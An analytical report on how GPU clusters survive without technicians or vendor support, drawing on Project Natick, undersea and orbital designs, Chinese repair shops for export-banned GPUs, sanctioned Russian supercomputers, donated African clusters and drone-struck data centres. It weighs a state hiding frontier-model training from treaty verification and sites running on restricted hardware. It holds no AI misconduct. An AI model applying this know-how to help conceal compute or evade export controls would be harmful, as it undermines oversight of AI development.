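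Hamilton's reasons for not repairing servers were mostly cost and human error. Hiring contractors to repair servers could cost 25% of a system's price over three years. A container without a service aisle also holds more machines, and its liquid cooling is less likely to leak if nobody opens the pipes after manufacture. Hamilton cites a finding that human administrative error causes 20–50% of system outages. Many of those errors were presumably bad settings rather than damaged parts, so this is weak evidence that technicians break servers.

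The design needs no technicians inside the container, but it still relies on site staff to look after the central power, cooling and network equipment, and on a supplier to replace the whole container at the end of its service life. An unsupported cluster might have no such staff or supplier.

In *Modular Data Centers* (2009), Vishwanath, Greenberg and Reed calculated how many extra servers a sealed container needs if nobody repairs it. If 10% fail each year, the container should start with 1,370 servers to keep at least 1,000 working for an average of three years. About half of such containers would drop below 1,000 sooner. Starting with about 1,425 would give a 99% chance of lasting the full three years.

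They also compared running every server from the start with keeping the extra ones switched off until needed. At yearly failure rates below 10%, the choice changed the container's life by no more than about 10%, even assuming that a server never fails while it is off. An owner therefore gains little by saving spares.

Shared parts are a bigger worry. Vishwanath and colleagues calculate that relying on a single network switch with a 5% chance of failing each year shortens a container's average life by five months, though the rates they give imply a little under three. That is only an average, and there is a 14% chance that the switch fails within three years and strands hundreds of healthy servers. Adding a second switch cuts the yearly risk to about 1%.

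All of this was still theoretical, and Hamilton's follow-up project, described in *Low Cost, Low Power Servers for Internet-Scale Services*, aimed to find out whether fail-in-place was viable.

### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick tested sealed computers on the seabed. In 2015, a capsule with one rack spent 105 days off California. In June 2018, the team lowered a steel cylinder about the size of a shipping container to a depth of 36 metres off Orkney, in Scotland. It held 864 servers in 12 racks, surrounded by dry nitrogen at normal pressure. Fans and seawater pipes carried away the heat, and a cable from the shore supplied power and data. Microsoft had planned for up to five years without maintenance but raised the cylinder in July 2020, after 25 months.

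Microsoft reported that the underwater servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. The trade publication DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 servers failed underwater (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 in an ordinary data centre (5.9%). These rates fit Microsoft's ratio, although Microsoft puts the number of underwater servers at 864. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight underwater failures instead of six, which would still be under 1%.

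The underwater servers' advantage is too large to be luck, but there were too few failures for the eightfold figure to be reliable. The land servers' true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 24 times the underwater rate.

Spencer Fowers, a member of the trial team, told Microsoft that the servers ran very well on what most land-based data centres would consider an unreliable grid. He did not say how many power cuts there were, so his remark is hard to compare with the damage recorded at Los Alamos.

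### Why so few servers failed

When the capsule came up, the team suggested two main explanations, which Microsoft presented as hypotheses to check: nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and there were no people inside to knock components. By 2021, Microsoft's preliminary analysis favoured the lack of humidity and oxygen, according to a statement quoted by the technology journalist Kurt Mackie (2021). DCD reports that Microsoft also credited the steady temperature outside.

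The trial couldn't separate these causes because the capsule differed from the land data centre in all of them. A third group of servers, in a locked room full of ordinary air, would have helped. If people do most of the damage, the owner of an unsupported site could get much of the benefit by locking the server room. If oxygen and moisture cause most of it, the owner needs an airtight room full of nitrogen, in which anyone without breathing equipment would suffocate.

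Microsoft's study of hard disks gives some support to the second explanation, since disks in its humid data centres failed about 2.4 times as often as those in dry ones. That ratio is well below Natick's eightfold advantage, so dryness alone may not explain it.

Microsoft later tried to protect servers on land by immersing them in tanks of cooling liquid. Mackie writes that if the tanks reduced failures, they could suit remote places where servicing is difficult, but they might not match Natick's results.

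### What the result means for GPUs

Natick's servers contained ordinary processors and reprogrammable chips but no GPUs, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The capsule drew 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server. A DGX B300 server draws about 50 times as much, so the same power could run only 16. More than 18 groups within Microsoft used the capsule, and much of their work was probably independent, unlike the work in a synchronous training job.

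Natick's control group on land had about 0.08 failures per 1,000 server-days, compared with the estimated 0.3 to 0.7 permanent failures for GPU servers. The older hardware was therefore probably four to nine times as durable as GPU servers, even without the nitrogen.

The effect of sealing a GPU cluster depends on how many of its failures come from corrosion and knocks. In the earlier scenario, servers fail permanently at 2% a month, leaving 62 of 128 after three years. Sealing would leave 117 if it cut the failure rate to an eighth, or about 101 if it cut the rate to a third. Both results are probably too optimistic, because nitrogen doesn't fix driver bugs, give a GPU more spare memory rows, or stop a chip that uses over 1,000 watts from overheating. If corrosion and knocks caused half of all permanent failures and sealing prevented every one, about 89 servers would be left.

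Natick also ran in an unusually favourable environment. Microsoft quotes project engineer Mike Shepperd as saying that 20 to 30 metres down "you're out of the weather". Although the capsule had no on-site technicians or supply of parts, it had plenty of expert support. Naval Group, a defence shipbuilder, made it, and Microsoft's engineers monitored the servers from shore throughout. Running servers without technicians or spare parts in a warehouse in a hot, dusty city would be a much harder test.

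Two years is also too short to show much wear, because parts such as fans and power supplies might last several years before failing in large numbers.

Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, told DCD, "My team worked on it, and it worked", but said she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Teague and colleagues date the end to 2024 and note that many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* quotes an outside expert who says people already complain about servicing servers in tanks on land. The difficulty of servicing is a good reason for Microsoft to keep its servers where technicians can reach them, but a much weaker one for an owner who has no technicians.

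### China's undersea data centres

The Chinese company Highlander now operates the only commercial undersea data centres, according to Teague and colleagues. It began tests off the island of Hainan in 2021, installed a first commercial capsule in 2023 and added a second, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. Its long-term target is 100 capsules. ITPro's article on the end of Natick describes all 100 as already underwater, but that seems to be the target rather than the current number.

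A second site, off Shanghai, began operating in May 2026, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). It takes its power directly from an offshore wind farm, as offshoreWIND.biz's *China Puts ‘World’s First’ Offshore Wind-Powered Underwater Data Centre into Operation* (2026) also reports. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* describes a 24-megawatt facility with 2,000 servers, but Teague and colleagues explain that 24 megawatts is the planned capacity and the site was running at 2.3 megawatts in May. Part of the site is above water, so it is a less strict test than Natick.

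No failure figures for either site seem to be public, and Highlander has not disclosed which chips it uses. If the first Hainan capsule has stayed underwater since 2023, it has already been there longer than Natick was, and its repair record would be better evidence than any of the projections above.

### Training a large model underwater

Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could break a future AI treaty by training a frontier model on the seabed. They consider a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Existing submarine cables can carry that much power, and the sea can absorb the heat. The cluster would fill 75 to 100 capsules, each using two megawatts, which is more power than any independently verified capsule has used. Each capsule would hold about 1,000 to 1,300 GPUs, roughly as many as the example cluster of 128 servers.

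Connecting the GPUs is harder. Copper cables reach about three metres and the usual short-range optical cables about 50, so the equipment must be close together. In a reference design for 8,192 GPUs, 256 switches connect to the servers and another 36 connect those switches to each other. In the same proportions, 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,100 switches connected to servers and 440 linking them. The study's figures are hundreds and dozens respectively, so it probably understates the size of the network. Even so, its conclusion that a determined state could build one seems reasonable.

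Upkeep is the severe obstacle, because nobody can reseat transceivers, clean fibres or replace failed links inside a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues think a well-resourced state could install many spare links and servers instead, but this would be very expensive and cause a long delay. They conclude that the project would make sense only for a state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency, and that such a state would probably find a site on land easier.

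Some of the evidence for this obstacle is weak. Teague and colleagues cite the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, but Meta attributed only 35 of them to network switches and cables. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about four network interruptions a day, and restarting or rerouting might resolve some of them.

They also argue that a less corrosive atmosphere would not reduce optical failures as it does chip failures. Natick didn't test this, and it may be partly wrong, because corroded contacts and dirty fibres cause some optical failures and a clean capsule full of dry nitrogen should reduce both. Lasers would still wear out, and vibration could still loosen connectors.

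At the estimated rate of permanent failures, 3–7% of the servers would break during a 100-day training run. In the worst case, every interruption would remove a server for good, even if the only fault were a loose plug. At Llama 3's overall interruption rate, the state would then lose 32% of its servers, so it would have to start with 46% more than it needed. That would be expensive but possible for a large state. The true figure is probably between these extremes, but this rough calculation leaves out failed switches that cut off many servers and bad links that slow the whole job without stopping it. The state would also have fewer working servers for its next model.

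Raising one capsule at a time for repair might reduce the waste. The American company Subsea Cloud claims it can retrieve its lighter capsules in 4 to 16 hours, but Teague and colleagues could not verify that any were operating. Natick's retrieval took a full day and needed unusually calm water. Repeated ship visits would also make a secret site easier to notice.

### The same problem on land

On land, anyone in the building can reach a transceiver. Teague and colleagues say an underground data centre would be much easier to maintain than an underwater one. Their strongest objection to the seabed is therefore about access, and it mostly disappears at a land site, even one with unskilled staff.

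If the example cluster of 128 servers trained constantly, network faults would interrupt it about 15 times a year at the rate seen in Llama 3's training. A helper with an AI adviser could reach each fault within minutes and try reseating the transceiver. If the transceiver is dead, the helper could replace it with one from a broken server. Between 14 and 33 servers would break each year, and each has about eight transceivers, so broken servers could supply well over 100 a year.

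An owner who only runs finished models could neglect most of this network, because a server that holds a whole model needs only a slower connection for requests and answers.

Unlike the capsule, the land site has to cope with dust, damp air and clumsy helpers. Natick raises the question of whether such a site should just lock the door. Suppose visits by helpers multiply the number of failures by *m*, and the helpers fix a fraction *r* of all failures. The visits are worthwhile if

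*m* × (1 − *r*) < 1

Helpers who fix half of the failures are therefore useful unless they double the failure rate. At first, beginners might do more harm than good with GPU boards but clearly help with transceivers, so the owner could let them replace only transceivers.

### Data centres in orbit

Computers in orbit are even harder to reach than those on the seabed. They avoid dust and damp air, but they have to withstand radiation and shed all their heat through radiators, which need an area of about 2,500 square metres per megawatt of computing.

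In an August 2026 paper, Turyshev takes the opposite approach to Natick and relies on robots to maintain the computers constantly. The one-megawatt reference design has ten independent 100-kilowatt units, an eleventh in reserve, and about 200 computing cartridges that robots can swap. The robots would carry out 393 to 419 operations a year. Rockets would deliver about 6.6 tonnes of replacements and supplies annually, roughly a tenth of the cluster's total mass, and spares would have to last the six months between deliveries. Turyshev warns that operators would frequently have to discard whole units if the design did not allow for maintenance.

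These are design values, and no working cluster has confirmed them. For example, Turyshev sets a target of 1–3% a year for the risk of losing an entire 100-kilowatt unit. Even if a builder met that target, a cluster of 11 units would lose between 0.6 and 1.7 units on average over five years, so the single reserve unit might not be enough. If the builder missed it, the cluster would lose units faster, and nobody could repair them.

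Flying a few GPUs can show that they work in orbit, but it provides little evidence for figures like these. Even if half of all such GPUs failed every year, one GPU would have an even chance of surviving a year. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% fail each year, an operator would need about 300 GPU-years without a failure. By comparison, Natick's main trial provided about 1,800 server-years.

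## Operators without vendor support and in unstable places

Microsoft's engineers chose to give up on-site repairs, but other operators lost some form of support because of export controls, sanctions or a lack of money, and kept their computers running. Few of them have published failure counts, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, company statements and the people who ran the machines.

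### The independent GPU repair trade in China

The United States banned sales of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs to China in September 2022, but Chinese companies still use many of them. Some presumably bought A100s in the two years before the ban, but the H100 went on sale only after it, so most H100s in China were probably smuggled in. NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace these GPUs there. In other countries, it usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years.

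Independent repair shops in China have filled the gap in vendor support. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, puts their number at about a dozen and says they work mostly on H100s. The information comes from two of the shops, both in Shenzhen, an electronics hub. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 its owners had set up a new business that repaired up to 500 AI chips a month. The other switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and says it can handle up to 200 a month.

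The shops test GPUs with software, repair fans and circuit boards, deal with memory faults and replace broken parts. The larger business advertises a test room with space for 256 servers, twice as many as in the example cluster, where it can run repaired GPUs as a customer would. Manufacturers are much stricter about who may do such work. Lenovo's *SXM5 GPU board assembly replacement (trained technician only)* restricts that job to Lenovo-certified technicians.

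Reuters does not explain what repairing memory involves, how many repairs succeed, or where the replacement parts come from. On a gaming GPU, the memory chips sit beside the processor, and a skilled person can unsolder one. On an H100, a shop would probably have to replace the processor along with the memory. Other broken GPUs are the obvious source of parts, and a shop that sees hundreds a month has far more to choose from than a single site would.

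The larger business charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, and the other shop charges about 10% of the GPU's original price. A new GPU costs far more. Traders in China were asking over 3 million yuan for a server with eight B200s, or about $52,000 per GPU. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without official support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in that view, and about a dozen repair companies have enough customers to stay in business.

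Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would mean that between a fifth and a half of GPUs need repair each year. By contrast, more than 99% of Delta's A100s needed no replacement in almost two and a half years. The two figures measure different things, since a repair can be as small as a new fan, and repairers mostly see broken GPUs. But even at 0.8% a year, the higher rate among Delta's H100s, it would take about a million GPUs to produce the 700 repairs a month that these two shops say they can do, which is implausible for hardware under an export ban. Either the shops run far below capacity, or GPUs in China fail much more often than Delta's did. The second is quite possible, because some GPUs there have run around the clock for years.

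The example cluster of 128 servers would need only four to nine GPU repairs a year from such a shop, if GPUs cause 28% of its 14 to 33 server failures, and those repairs would cost at most about $25,000 in total. An owner in southern China who lost NVIDIA's repair service would therefore lose very little computing, if the shops can fix most of what they receive.

### Russian operators after 2022

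When Western technology companies left Russia in 2022, Russian operators lost help with building their supercomputers as well as repairing them. T-invariant's *“Sunny Peak” of Sparrow Hills* (2024), an investigation by an independent Russian outlet, describes how engineers from companies such as NVIDIA and Intel used to help build the country's supercomputers, sometimes spending days on one problem with the Russian developers. Sergey Abramov, a Russian supercomputer specialist, told T-invariant that importing the chips without this help is only "half a job", because the largest machines use chips so new that they are not yet fully proven.

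Moscow State University nevertheless opened a supercomputer for AI research, MSU-270, in 2023, with NVIDIA hardware that came through a Chinese intermediary. An engineer who knows NVIDIA's rules told T-invariant that a buyer without official support loses 20–30% of a machine's performance but still gets a working machine. At a failure rate of 2% a month, the example cluster would take 11 to 18 months to lose that much. However, the 20–30% figure is one person's estimate, and the university never submitted MSU-270 to the international ranking of supercomputers, which would have required a measured speed.

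Older Russian supercomputers are unreliable. Scientists at the nuclear research institute in Dubna described theirs to T-invariant as "outdated and constantly breaking down". Lomonosov-2, the older machine at Moscow State University, also breaks down regularly, according to The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter*. Sanctions are only part of the explanation. Lomonosov-2 dates from 2014, according to the TOP500 ranking, and T-Platforms, the Russian company that built it, collapsed after the authorities prosecuted its founder. The machine was still in use in 2026, though nobody has reported how many of its servers work.

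The Russian machine most similar to the example cluster is Chervonenkis, which belongs to Yandex, the country's largest internet company. Yandex's *Supercomputers* page lists it with 199 servers and 1,592 A100s. It was already running in November 2021. In October 2026, Yandex said it would keep using Chervonenkis and two other machines to train language models. Chervonenkis had by then been without NVIDIA's official support for about 55 months. If it had lost 2% of its servers a month over that time, with no repairs, about 65 would have been left. Yandex has not said how many still work, but it would have little reason to plan more training on a machine that had lost two-thirds of its servers.

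Yandex had its own engineers and could still get parts. Several people in the industry told T-invariant that Yandex, the bank Sber and the telecoms company MTS had all upgraded supercomputers with unofficial imports. The Insider found that Russian server companies depended on components from Taiwan, China and South Korea, which arrived through intermediaries. Parts became harder to get but remained available.

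Local companies have taken over some of the manufacturers' work. The Russian server maker Yadro tested its servers with up to four NVIDIA H200 GPUs each, according to www1.ru's *Компания YADRO интегрировала новейшие ускорители NVIDIA в свои серверы для ИИ* (2026). Yadro can presumably service the servers but not the GPUs inside them. VTB, another bank, began moving its AI work to Chinese GPUs in March 2026, and the makers of those GPUs may be more willing to support a Russian customer.

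Ordinary companies have also kept old equipment in service. The distributor OCS surveyed 173 of them in spring 2025 for *Корпоративные парки серверов и СХД в 2025 году* (2025), a report on corporate servers and storage. In two-thirds of the companies, the equipment averaged more than three years old, so much of it dated from before the suppliers left. Local technical support was cited by 36% as a reason for choosing Russian brands. OCS sells servers, and it surveyed only companies that had bought new equipment in 2024, so the results exclude companies that had to manage without buying.

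Sanctions seem to have limited the growth of Russian computing more than the upkeep of existing machines. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes an industry struggling to find the chips and electricity it needed to expand.

### Donated supercomputers in southern Africa

Universities in southern Africa, by contrast, received plenty of hardware but had few people who could run it. The HPC Ecosystems Project, which South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing manages, divides retired supercomputers into racks and gives these to universities and research institutes. The first racks came from Ranger, a Texas supercomputer that was among the world's fastest in 2008 and was shut down in 2013. Johnston, Timm and colleagues report in *Ten years of the HPC Ecosystems Project* that the project had delivered 35 systems to 11 countries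 by the end of 2023.

Many of the early machines never did useful work. By about 2018, 15 sites had received hardware and only six had it running, at least one of them with serious software bugs. Three of the nine sites that used the project's own software had working machines, compared with three of the five that put together their own. The remaining site had installed nothing.

Johnston and colleagues do not list broken hardware among their main reasons. Some of the people universities sent for training had never used Linux, the operating system these machines run. The project had written its own software, so nobody outside it could help, and the software lacked drivers for Ranger's network hardware. Some sites had no suitable storage or management server, and some had managers who were in no hurry. Customs and shipping delays held up other machines for months or even years.

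Problems with power and cooling are probably under-represented in this record because the project screened sites for both. From the start, it asked whether a site had a suitable room, enough power and cooling, and a way to get a full rack through the building. It later required an assessment before allocating a machine. *HPC Ecosystems Project* (Johnston, 2026), a presentation by the project's leader, still lists power, cooling, a network connection, administrators and people who want to use the machine as requirements.

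Training helped less than the organisers expected. A short course could teach someone to install a cluster but not to manage one day to day. Training also made people more attractive to other employers, and when they left, the project's staff sometimes had to return to train their successors. Johnston and colleagues now recommend at least two technical people per site. They also found that staff at the sites were reluctant to use the project's online group to ask about things they didn't know, so they missed out on help.

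An AI adviser would be well suited to several of these problems. It could write drivers and configure software, no other employer could hire it away, and beginners could ask it questions in private. The project itself made some progress by having experts do some of the work beforehand. In 2017 the University of Namibia tried OpenHPC, free software maintained by a worldwide community, and found that it supported Ranger's network hardware. The project adopted OpenHPC and later sent out management servers with it already installed, so that sites only had to switch them on.

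Namibia's machine shows how long simple hardware can last. The university has run a Ranger rack since 2017, with 24 of its 48 servers running and 24 kept as spares (Shapopi, Limbo and Backes, 2023, *Namibia’s first high performance computer*). At the failure rate of Microsoft's land-based control group, 24 servers would need less than one spare a year. In tests, the running servers averaged 82.4 billion calculations a second each, almost the same as the 82.8 billion they averaged in 2008. A second donated rack, with 40 newer servers, was not yet running by 2023.

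Another Ranger system sat unused at Sol Plaatje University in South Africa until a team there revived it. NICIS's *Bringing old giants back to life* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the team had 41 of 48 servers running, 18 years after they were made. The team rebuilt network drivers, changed the start-up process to use less memory and set up each server by hand. They were still working to make the system stable enough for routine use.

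Both universities connect the surviving Ranger servers through ordinary gigabit Ethernet instead of the original high-speed network. The team at Sol Plaatje got almost perfect efficiency from 41 servers on a calculation that splits into independent pieces, but training a large model on such a network would be extremely slow. The servers are also far simpler and much less powerful than GPU servers. On the same standard benchmark, all 48 of Namibia's servers together would reach less than a third of the speed of one A100 in Chervonenkis. The project is therefore better evidence about the people a cluster needs than about how long GPUs last.

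### Heat, dust and cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mining has little in common with AI computing, so it is a poor guide to running an AI cluster at a site with heat, dust and weak government. A mining machine repeats one simple calculation and sends out a tiny amount of data. It needs no fast link to its neighbours and keeps no checkpoints, so when it overheats or fills with dust, the mine loses only that machine's output. The machine is also cheap enough to throw away, whereas a server with eight B200s cost over $400,000 in China in 2025. Inference with a whole model on each server is the AI work most like mining, but each failure costs far more. A mine could survive for years in a hot shed with hardly any skilled repair because its owner had cheap electricity and kept buying new machines.

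The Gulf offers better evidence that an operator with full support can manage heat and dust. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, ran groups of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and sold computing from them to the public until drone attacks stopped them. These were general-purpose sites, and dense AI racks would be harder to cool, but they show that an operator with chillers, filters, spare parts and trained staff can run large numbers of servers in a desert climate.

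### Repairs after air strikes

Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early March 2026, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and water from fire suppression further damaged some sites, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

AWS's estimate of the repair time kept growing. It first expected to restore one site's connections within hours. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that AWS then said recovery would take "at least a day", because it had to repair buildings, cooling and power, work with local authorities and make sure its staff were safe. By 3 March AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE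 and Bahrain* (2026). In early May, two months into the outages, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

Some of that time had little to do with repair skill, because even an expert crew can't rebuild a power room while the site is under attack. Drones struck Bahrain again a few weeks after the first attack, and the last reported strike came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Both regions also remained partly in operation, so the several months is the time to full restoration, not the length of a total outage.

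AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that one can take over when another fails, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. AWS could still tell customers to move their work to other parts of the world. An isolated cluster would have nowhere to send its work, and any spare servers in the same building could burn too.

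In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centres in Russia belonging to Yandex and Sber. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reports hits on three sites. Accounts of the damage conflict. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), based on interviews with computing specialists, concludes that fire and smoke probably seriously damaged all three Yandex supercomputers. Their cooling systems use outside air, which could have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing ruined NVIDIA chips could take years.

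Eleven days later, Yandex said all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex had an obvious reason to reassure its customers, while the specialists were estimating the damage from outside. The machines were still offline at the time. Moving them meant disconnecting hundreds of servers and thousands of cables and then reassembling everything. If Yandex restarts them without losing many servers, its staff will have done one of the hardest jobs in running a cluster, without official help from the manufacturer.

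### Where repair skill has grown

Repair skill can grow quickly outside official channels, as it did in Shenzhen. The larger repair business there went from repairing its first AI chips to repairing as many as 500 a month in well under a year. But it already had 15 years of experience with gaming GPUs, and it operated in a city full of electronics companies and a country where buying and repairing restricted GPUs is legal. Its many customers also gave its technicians constant practice.

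A single cluster cannot give a technician that much practice. The example cluster would have four to nine broken GPUs a year, so it would take more than 50 years to accumulate as many as the Shenzhen business can repair in a month. A technician could still learn to reseat cables and swap whole GPUs, especially with an AI's guidance. Learning to repair GPUs would be much harder, and the site would probably have to send broken ones to a place like Shenzhen or bring in someone who had worked there.

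None of these cases comes from a lawless place. Russian operators had a large pool of engineers and a working state. The southern African universities had support from a national computing centre, yet some of their newly trained administrators soon left for other employers. A skilled repairer in a war zone, with one customer and a few broken GPUs a year, would have even more reason to leave.
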